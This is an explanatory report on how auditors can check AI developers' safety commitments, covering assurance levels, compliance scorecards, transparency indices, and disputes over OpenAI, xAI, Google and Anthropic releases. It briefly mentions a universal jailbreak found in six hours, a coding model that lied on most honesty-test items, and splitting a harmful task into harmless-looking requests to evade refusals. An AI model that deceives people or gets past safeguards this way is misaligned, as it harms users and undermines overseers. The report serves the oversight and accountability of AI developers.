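Readers can easily overrate an auditor's statement that "nothing has come to our attention." An auditor who has only read the developer's system card can truthfully write this, since the developer was unlikely to include evidence of a broken promise. Readers therefore need to know what the auditor did as well as what the auditor concluded. If the auditor spent a month going through test logs and found nothing, that is some evidence that the developer kept its commitments.

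### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale for frontier AI, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, auditors spend longer, see more information and rely less on the company's word. The scale uses three common terms for access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they also see some internal information, and with white-box access they see everything, including the weights.

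| Level | Duration | Access | Reliance on the company's statements | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Usually a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with the option to switch filters off; an organization chart, signed statements and a little other internal information | Heavy: the auditor takes them largely at face value | Achievable, with early pilots done |
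| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Partial: they guide the work, but the conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathers | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data, internal safety messages and authority to examine anything | Small: the auditor verifies every important part of the safety case | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
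| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | None on trust: the auditor allows for a company that is trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads the documents and interviews a few key people. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing through an API, that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is close to the negative wording of limited assurance. The auditor could miss a capability that takes skill to draw out, a gap between the documents and what staff do, or a system that the company didn't mention, and would have little chance of catching a deliberate lie.

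At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. They could then report that they had reproduced the company's results and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They have a good chance of noticing if the company published only its most flattering results. They still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a secret training run.

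AAL-3 auditors watch major decisions as the company makes them, and track its computing use closely enough to say there were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think someone who believed the company would deceive its auditors whenever it could would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for such cases, including a possible agreement between the United States and China on safety standards. Its methods come partly from arms control, and it would probably need governments to take part.

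The two upper levels are still largely research projects. Brundage and colleagues write that AAL-3 looks very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible for now, so the dates in the table depend on large investments starting soon and are best read as hopes. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI now and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimate costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the upper two.

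Every level on this scale requires an auditor to have more than published documents. Even at AAL-1, the auditor needs signed statements from the company, versions of the model that the public can't use, and access to the model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Brundage and colleagues class METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but they concede that work at this level wouldn't qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

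### What a review of documents could conclude

Homewood and colleagues would accept a lower tier of evidence as a starting point. They describe three packages for a compliance review. The cheapest, which they call minimalist, can rely entirely on structural documents, the tier that includes system cards, organization charts and board minutes. The company hires one of the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC or Deloitte) to grade the safety framework as written. It commissions a review whenever it likes and does not commit to delaying anything because of the findings. The public learns that the review happened, but learns the result only if the company chooses to share it.

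In the more ambitious package, the accounting firm brings in an AI evaluation firm. The reviewers also read procedural documents, interview staff and test a light set of controls. The review is annual. The company publishes the overall result and delays certain actions, such as a model release, until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive package, more specialists take part, and the reviewers use evidence from all four tiers and test a detailed set of controls. The company publishes a summary of the findings, and a wider range of failures can delay its plans.

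Suppose a framework requires an internal safety committee to approve every release. In a minimalist review, the reviewer could conclude that the committee exists on paper and that, according to the minutes, the board heard about its approval of the latest model. In the more ambitious review, the reviewer could also follow the request for that model from the first email to the final decision, and ask committee members what information they had. The reviewer could compare the safeguards the committee approved with the system's logs and settings only in the comprehensive review.

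Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that a minimalist review will probably produce generic recommendations, because the reviewer can't see how processes work from day to day. They also point out that a company with no fixed schedule might commission reviews only when it expects to do well, and that the Big Four accounting firms know little about frontier AI. This lack of expertise matters more when the reviewer has only documents, since it takes some knowledge of AI testing to notice what a system card leaves out. A lenient verdict could be worse than none if it gives the company and the public a false sense of security. In its favor, the minimalist review is cheap, exposes few secrets and may get a reluctant company used to outsiders.

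The minimalist review and AAL-1 both offer only limited assurance, though both give the auditor more evidence than the public has. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model and may find a dangerous ability that the developer missed, but sees few records of how the company makes decisions. A minimalist reviewer may read the board minutes without ever testing the model. Both would probably fail to notice that engineers had quietly switched off a filter for one group of customers.

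### When a true finding misleads

A conclusion about one system can be correct and still give the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways this error can happen.

The first is portfolio blindness, where an audit of one model misses problems with the others. A company usually runs many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and special versions for customers. An auditor might correctly find that the main chatbot has good safeguards, while staff use an internal model that can change the company's code and has hardly any safeguards.

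Configuration drift happens when the system around a model changes. Even if the weights are identical to those the auditor tested, the company may have since given the model a web browser, relaxed a filter or sent some users to a different version. The auditor's finding may then no longer be true.

A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. A model might refuse to plan a cyberattack when asked in a chat, but do every step of the planning when software splits the job into dozens of small requests, because no single step looks harmful. Conversely, strong controls around a model with alarming abilities may keep the risk low.

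In a boundary mismatch, a company might protect its public product with careful logins, usage limits and monitoring, but leave the stored weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the product's safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

Auditors who work from published reports are especially prone to these errors, because companies mostly publish reports about the models they release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover whole companies. That is sensible for a claim about a company's overall risk, but many commitments are narrower. If a developer promises to test each model before release, an auditor can give a good verdict on one release, as long as the auditor specifies the model and the date and nobody presents the verdict as covering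 the whole company.

### A test for reusing a report

The six questions below combine the rules on evidence in ISA 500 with what Brundage and colleagues write about AI systems. No standard-setter has adopted these questions as a test. An auditor should ask them about each claim separately, because a report can contain good evidence for one claim and almost none for another.

1. **Who wrote it?** The auditor needs to know who ran the test and who wrote it up, who paid them, and whether the developer could edit the result.
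2. **Which version of the model does it cover?** A product name isn't enough, since a developer can change the model and keep the name.
3. **What were the conditions?** These include the tools and time the model had, the number of attempts, and whether the filters were on. The conditions have to match the claim. Results with the filters on are no guide to what a thief could do with the weights.
4. **How old is it, and what has changed?** Under ISA 500, auditors can reuse evidence from an earlier audit if they have determined whether anything has changed that affects its relevance. A developer's report deserves at least as much caution.
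5. **Can the auditor trace it to records?** A score should lead back to logs from which someone else could work it out again. Companies delete electronic records, so the auditor may have to ask early for the company to keep them.
6. **Does anything independent support it?** The second source has to know something for itself. A news article that quotes the system card adds nothing.

If a company's report covers the wrong version or the wrong conditions, or is out of date, the auditor needs new evidence, because better records of the same test won't help. If the problem is that nobody outside the company has confirmed the report, the auditor may be able to confirm the claim by checking the original records or asking an outside source.

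Take an invented model, Larch, which a developer releases on 3 March. Its system card contains four claims:

- Larch solved 36 of 120 hacking tasks, or 30%, and the developer's threshold for extra safeguards is 50%.
- Its filters blocked 1,960 of 2,000 dangerous requests about biology.
- An outside firm found no serious signs of deception.
- The company's safety committee approved the release.

On 20 May the developer updates Larch by training it further on programming, adding a web browser and replacing the filters. The developer keeps the name and doesn't publish a new card. In September an auditor wants to know whether the developer has kept its promises to test every version for hacking ability, add safeguards above the threshold, keep its filters effective and get the committee's approval for each release.

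An auditor can't draw any conclusion about the May version from the hacking score on the card. More programming training or the browser could have raised the score, and the card doesn't show whether the new score would be nearer 35% or 60%. The auditor needs the test records for May. The developer may have run the test without publishing the results, so the lack of a new card doesn't prove that it skipped the test.

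The score is still useful for the March version. The developer's staff ran the test, so the auditor should trace the score to the logs, recount the successes and check how many attempts the model had at each task. The auditor should also look for other runs, because the 30% would be accurate but misleading if the developer tested Larch three times and published the lowest score.

The claim about filters has been out of date since 20 May, when the developer replaced them. Even in March, it depended on which 2,000 requests the developer chose, because the filters might have blocked nearly all the crude requests but missed the clever ones. To find out whether the present filters work, the auditor has to test them or find someone independent who has.

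An outside firm made the finding on deception, but the developer commissioned the work and summarized it in the card. The auditor should get the full report from the firm and check what the firm tested and for how long. If the firm had two days and no access to the model's chain of thought, "no serious signs" is a weak finding. The finding is also about the March model, and further training can change a model's behaviour, so the auditor would need a reason to think it still held in September.

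The claim that the committee approved the release in March does not become less reliable with age, and the auditor should be able to check it against the committee's minutes. The auditor still has to find out whether the May update counts as a release under the framework. If it does, there should be a second approval.

The card would be of some use to the auditor even for the claims it can't prove. It names the tests and the threshold, and commits the developer to specific numbers that the records must match. If the March logs showed 150 hacking tasks instead of the 120 on the card, the auditor would have to find out what happened to the other 30 and would have reason to examine the rest of the card more closely.

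## Compliance scores drawn from public documents

Several groups have scored AI companies using documents the companies publish. Some score whether a company kept its promises and others score how good the promises are, so the same company can do well on one scale and badly on another.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, two to seven for each commitment. They took the wording from the commitments. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own publications contained enough evidence for a yes. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024.

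Wang and colleagues first gathered documents by hand. Then they asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what each company had done on each question, and read the pages it linked to. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but companies passed about half the questions, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

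The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which signed about a year after most of the others, came last with four points (13.3%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. A company could earn two points for sharing information just by being a member, which accounts for a little of the gap.

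| Commitment | Average score | Where companies gained or lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies with no audio or image models passed automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
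| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share non-public information with the government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they cover every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
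| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% or 17% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The eight companies that make audio or image models averaged 83.9% on marking AI-generated content, higher than for any other commitment. The high score is therefore not due only to the automatic passes.

The paper reports two averages for the model weights commitment because it scores Palantir, a data analytics company, inconsistently. Palantir gets zero in the text, which produces the 17% average in the abstract, and full marks in the charts, which produces the 22.9% in the results. Its total score is 36.7% with the zero and 46.7% with full marks. Readers can find the error because the researchers published every individual score.

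### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June. The institute uses a wider range of sources than Wang and colleagues, including journalism and outside benchmarks. It also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about. They could choose how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

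Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C and Meta a D+ (1.32), while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI missed the 2.3 needed for a C+ by only 0.02. One passage in the full report gives it a C+, but the report's tables give it a C, as do the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so readers may make too much of its drop to a C.

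The Index measures more than compliance. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could keep every promise it had made and still lose marks on both. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its views affect what it chooses to measure.

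### Ratings of the frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks themselves. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the matter and 100% for exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI rated twelve companies and found risk management weak or very weak at all of them, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. Anthropic had the highest score, 35%.

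Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tested whether the scores are low because SaferAI's criteria are impossible to meet. The test used a hypothetical company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers. It would score 51%, almost three times the median, so most companies could score much higher by copying one another. The remaining 49% would require practices that no company has yet written into its framework.

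SaferAI's ratings mainly measure the quality of companies' promises, because its reviewers worked from the companies' frameworks. A company that ignored its own excellent framework could still get a high score.

### Why the ratings differ

Four companies appear in all three sets of ratings, and xAI appears in two.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Framework, July 2025 (SaferAI) | Framework, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
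|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 35% | B- | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | 22% | C- | D+ |
| xAI | not a signatory | 18% | D | F |

The order of the companies hardly changes. OpenAI and Anthropic swap places, but they were only one question apart in the White House study. That gap is too small to mean much, because the two scorers disagreed on a quarter of the answers.

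The score levels differ far more, mostly because the two groups asked different questions. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met what they considered a minimum standard. SaferAI compared each framework with an ideal of risk management. OpenAI can therefore score 83% on the first scale and 33% on the second without either group being wrong.

Meta's results differ partly because the groups used different evidence. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child abuse. They knew that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit helpful steps even when other conduct contradicted them. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index called Meta "notorious for kids'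 safety issues" and cited a jury finding of $375 million. To judge whether Meta protects children, an auditor would need both kinds of evidence and a clearer statement of what Meta had promised.

The ratings also have different dates. Google DeepMind and Meta published fuller frameworks before the 2026 Index, so a better grade for either could reflect a real improvement.

Agreement between two ratings is weaker evidence when they share a source. For its safety frameworks domain, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and consulted the evidence SaferAI had collected, although its own panel decided the grades. If SaferAI missed a passage in a framework, the panel could easily have missed it too.

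### When silence is evidence

Wang and colleagues give a zero when their search finds no document good enough to earn the point. A company that kept its promise may still get a zero because it said nothing publicly or because the search missed the evidence. Companies remove old documents from their websites and place others several pages deep.

Adobe, for example, says that it red-teams Firefly, its image generator, but it got no point for internal red-teaming because it didn't make clear which risks the testing covers. Amazon got no point for detecting insider threats because the researchers found no evidence specific to Nova, its family of models. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and presumably monitors for insider threats in some parts of the company, so this zero is a poor guide to its security practices.

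Wang and colleagues defend scoring companies on disclosure, even though the companies had mostly not promised to publish proof of compliance. They point out that the commitments were public and attracted a good deal of attention, and that the companies have said they support transparency. They also think most companies could reveal more without harming their security, finances or reputation. Even for model weights, where secrecy is easiest to justify, at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points.

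This is a good argument for giving companies low marks for openness. But it doesn't show that they broke their commitments, and the 53% isn't the share of promises they kept.

A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise when companies that keep the promise usually say so. Suppose, for illustration, that half of 100 companies run a bug bounty, and that 90% of those say so publicly, since a bounty that nobody knows about attracts no reports. Then 55 companies are silent and only five of them, or 9%, have a bounty, so silence is strong evidence that a company has none. Now suppose that half of the 100 have a programme to detect insider threats, but only 20% of those mention it. Ninety companies are silent and 40 of them, or 44%, have the programme, so silence barely moves the estimate from 50%. Wang and colleagues also point to the incentive to publicise bounties when they call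 the low scores on them especially surprising.

This problem hardly affects SaferAI's scores, because SaferAI grades the framework. If a framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, that gap is a fault whatever the company does in private.

The Future of Life Institute handled missing disclosures in two other ways. It did not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it and any grade would have been a guess. On other topics, it surveyed the companies. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta and Google DeepMind supplied some information through the survey or through related documents, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Even so, the institute admits that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little about them.

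For example, Google released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher describes the case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies. The group found no new evaluations for the release and asked Google about this.

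A Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The company later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the release, Google published Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If Google did run the extra tests before 12 February, it may have kept its promise without publishing anything. A search of Google's website can't settle whether it did, but dated test records naming the model would.

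### Credit for unproven claims

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point for detecting insider threats because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had a programme for doing so. Anthropic may well run a good programme, but a statement in a policy does not prove that anyone monitored the access logs.

The scorers did reject some claims. Salesforce said its bug bounty helped it meet the commitment on reporting flaws, but it got no point because it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it shared information by publishing documents about its models, but the scorers didn't count this because they required sharing beyond what the public could already read. Strict questions can help scorers identify irrelevant or incomplete claims, but they do little to help them detect claims that are specific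 and false.

The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, which it lists as a significant limitation. It also uses outside evidence, so it can sometimes tell when a company's practice doesn't match its policy. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well for quality, but the reviewers marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticizing the company, and had suppressed dissent in other cases.

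A false claim may be an honest mistake. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that its promise to pause created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But staff who decide a close case under such pressure could sincerely reach the wrong conclusion, which would then appear in the system card.

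The average score of 53.3% could be higher or lower than the share of commitments the companies kept, because some companies get no credit for things they did and others get credit for things they may not have done.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders have sometimes used public documents to allege that a developer broke its own framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In the introduction to the system card, OpenAI writes that it is "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledges that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

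OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also carry out long tasks without human help (long-range autonomy), and that it had no robust way to evaluate this ability. Two outside critics, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework. Gallagher's account includes OpenAI's defence, but it comes from the group that published the complaint.

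A scorer could settle much of this from the public documents, which contain the framework's wording, OpenAI's classification of the model, and its admission on page 29. A scorer who read only the introduction would have given OpenAI credit for the safeguards.

The remaining dispute was mostly over what one clause meant. A neutral person could settle that from the text, but Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release. Internal records would show how OpenAI's staff had understood the clause. If a memo from before the release used the narrower reading, that would suggest the company had at least applied its rule in good faith. If that reading first appeared after someone questioned the release, it would look more like an excuse.

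OpenAI's reply also has a weakness visible without access to its files. Even on OpenAI's own reading, the safeguards were required if the model had long-range autonomy. If OpenAI couldn't test for that autonomy properly, it would have had trouble showing that the safeguards weren't required. It might have had other evidence, which an auditor should ask for.

A complaint about xAI was simpler to assess because the rule set a numerical threshold. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. An auditor only needs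 to determine whether the framework exempted coding models when xAI released this one, which should be clear from the published text.

The expert panel for the AI Safety Index wants OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable, which would make it easier for outsiders to tell when a company has breached one. Until then, a count of alleged breaches will most disadvantage the companies that made the clearest promises.

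## What published safety reports leave out

A scorer can give a developer credit for publishing a test result even if the scorer can't check it. To check the result, a second party needs to know the test conditions, and it helps to know what the testers agreed with the developer. Testers may report less if they had two days instead of two months and needed the developer's approval to publish.

### What twenty reports contained

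In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list what readers need to know about a test. They based the list on 25 earlier papers about AI evaluation and refined it in interviews with ten experts. Developers and testers could publish the information as a separate "audit card" or add it to a system card. Staufer and colleagues also want testers to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

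They then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025. Developers wrote most of them, including the system card for OpenAI's o1, and outside testers such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote the rest. For each item, a report got 2 points for comprehensive coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for leaving it out.

| Type of information | What a report should state | Average score out of 2 |
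|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the testers examined and why, and what changes would make the result obsolete | 1.25 |
| Method | How they ran the test and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Review and communication | Who reviewed the work and how readers can correct it, with a summary and definitions | 1.10 |
| Auditors' identity | The testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Access and resources | How much of the system they could see, whether the safeguards were on, and how much time, money and computing power they had | 0.35 |
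| Integrity | How the developer chose the testers, who paid them, and any conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

Most reports describe the test itself fairly well, but very few describe the terms on which the testers worked. Only seven of the 20 reports cover access and resources at all, and none does so comprehensively. Three address integrity, but they mostly discuss the people hired to provide a human score for comparison, not the testers. The average score for review is misleadingly high because a report could earn marks for a clear summary. Only four reports mention peer review or quality assurance before publication, and none states what would make its findings obsolete.

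A low score may mean only that the testers had too little time or computing power, and readers can't tell from 13 of the reports whether that was the case.

A company can report much more in one document than in another. Google's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44 across all the items. The two lowest-scoring documents covered Gemma 2, one of its smaller models with public weights, though Google evidently knew how to write a fuller report.

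Staufer and colleagues scored only how thoroughly tests were reported, so a bad test could score well. A report would earn full marks for review if its authors said that nobody had reviewed it and explained why. The three-point scale is coarse, and the sample ends in February 2025, before some much longer system cards came out. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi describes Anthropic's card for that model as a 150-page book and contrasts it with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro. But he complains that both companies mention tests they learned a lot from and withhold the results.

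Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually give outside testers non-public access under individually negotiated contracts, which the public rarely sees. Developers can also substantially influence when the testing happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. In a system card, "external testing" might therefore refer to a thorough investigation or to a few days with an early version of the model.

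OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how the safeguards that outsiders test can differ from the ones a developer launches. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but AISI couldn't properly test that configuration. Anyone who read only that AISI had tested GPT-5.5's safeguards might assume it had approved the ones OpenAI launched.

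### Scores for transparency

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in the 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, and about the use and effects of their models after release.

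The drop of 18 points overstates how much companies changed, because the researchers revised the indicators for the 2025 edition and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. A high score also doesn't mean that a company's model is safe, or even that an auditor could check its safety tests. A developer could earn many points by describing its training data without disclosing how much time its testers had.

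### Standard formats

One reason testers leave out their terms of access is that hardly anyone asks for them. Staufer and colleagues read 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies on AI evaluation. Only two of them asked testers to report their access and resources, and eight asked about the integrity of the process. (Later sections cover what California and the EU now require.)

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a more detailed standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which at first applies only to tests for chemical and biological risks. Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat a test is relevant to and describes the questions and how it graded the answers, with an example. It states which version of the model it tested and how it tried to get the best performance out of that version. It reports the results with their uncertainty, compares them with human performance where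 it can, and explains how they affected its judgement of the risk. The proposal comes with a three-page template and examples of good answers. STREAM is voluntary and has no inspectors, but anyone can use the template to check what a system card leaves out.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a broader scheme for the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort the G7 countries began in 2023 to agree on rules for advanced AI. Participating organizations answer a questionnaire on seven subjects: how they identify risks, how they manage them and secure their systems, what they publish about their models, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and how their work benefits society. The OECD published the first 20 sets of answers in April 2025.

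The OECD publishes the answers to its voluntary questionnaire without auditing them. Companies answer mostly in their own words and about the company as a whole. A company may say that it uses outside testers without describing the conditions of any particular test, so the questionnaire is more useful for comparing companies' general practices than for checking a claim about one model.

A shared format makes reports easier to compare. Suppose two developers fill in the same template for the same biology test, and their models score 40% and 55%. If the template shows that both models had the same questions, tools and number of attempts, a reader can compare the scores. If one developer left the number of attempts blank, the reader can see the omission, which might go unnoticed in 150 pages of prose.

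The format can't show whether the answers are true. The first developer might have written that it tested a version without safety training when it used the public version, which refused a third of the questions. The form would be complete and the score comparable, but the model would look less dangerous than it is. An auditor would need the test logs to discover this.

### Anthropic's claim about the speed of its research

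Two claims from September 2026 show how much a reader can check. The first is in the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports that, by its own measurements, AI has not produced a "sustained" doubling in the speed of the company's development work, and that the model is far from able to replace its research staff.

The claim matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at two years' progress in one year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

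An outsider can check a few things related to the claim. The card is dated and names the model, so it's clear which version of the policy applied. Anthropic also writes that Opus 5.5 is at or slightly above the level of Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research. Customers can't easily test that directly, but they can compare Opus 5.5 with Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards. They would learn something about what the model can do, but not how fast Anthropic's research is going. Standard tests may not help much either. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the company's autonomy tests were "fully saturated", meaning that models already score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

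For the claim itself, the reader has to trust Anthropic on four points:

- **The measures.** Anthropic chose them and holds the data.
- **The starting point.** A doubling depends on which earlier period counts as normal.
- **The cause.** Research can also speed up because a company hires people, buys computers or has a good idea, and only the part due to AI counts here.
- **The duration.** A jump over two months may or may not be "sustained".

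Small differences in any of these could change the answer. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the card's estimate was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which isn't far below the threshold.

Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the firm Frontier Design among the model's external evaluators. The system card includes METR's summary, which METR (2026) also published with a note on its own independence. METR was unpaid. It tested the model through an API over ten business days, using five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

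This kind of detail makes the word "consistent" easier to interpret, and few of the reports that Staufer and colleagues read contain it. METR asked whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, so its work was relevant. But it relied mainly on how well the model did on long, difficult tasks, and says it was not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold. An auditor could cite METR's summary as weak support for Anthropic's claim, but not as confirmation.

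Six weeks later, METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*), with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it was very unsure of that figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

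These numbers don't prove that the September claim was false. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up due to AI is about 1.7 times, still below two. That is only one way to divide the credit, and the uncertainty is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below two. METR's estimate also included newer models. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, released after Opus 5.5, had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it added data on models that Anthropic hadn't released. thezvi thinks that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

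METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an earlier date. Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Someone who read the Opus 5.5 card in September could learn Anthropic's conclusion, but couldn't have discovered this disagreement or judged who was right.

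### OpenAI's claim about jailbreaks

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It cites offline tests and jailbreak testing by OpenAI staff and outsiders. The overview gives no figures for this claim and doesn't name the outside testers, but it refers readers to the system card.

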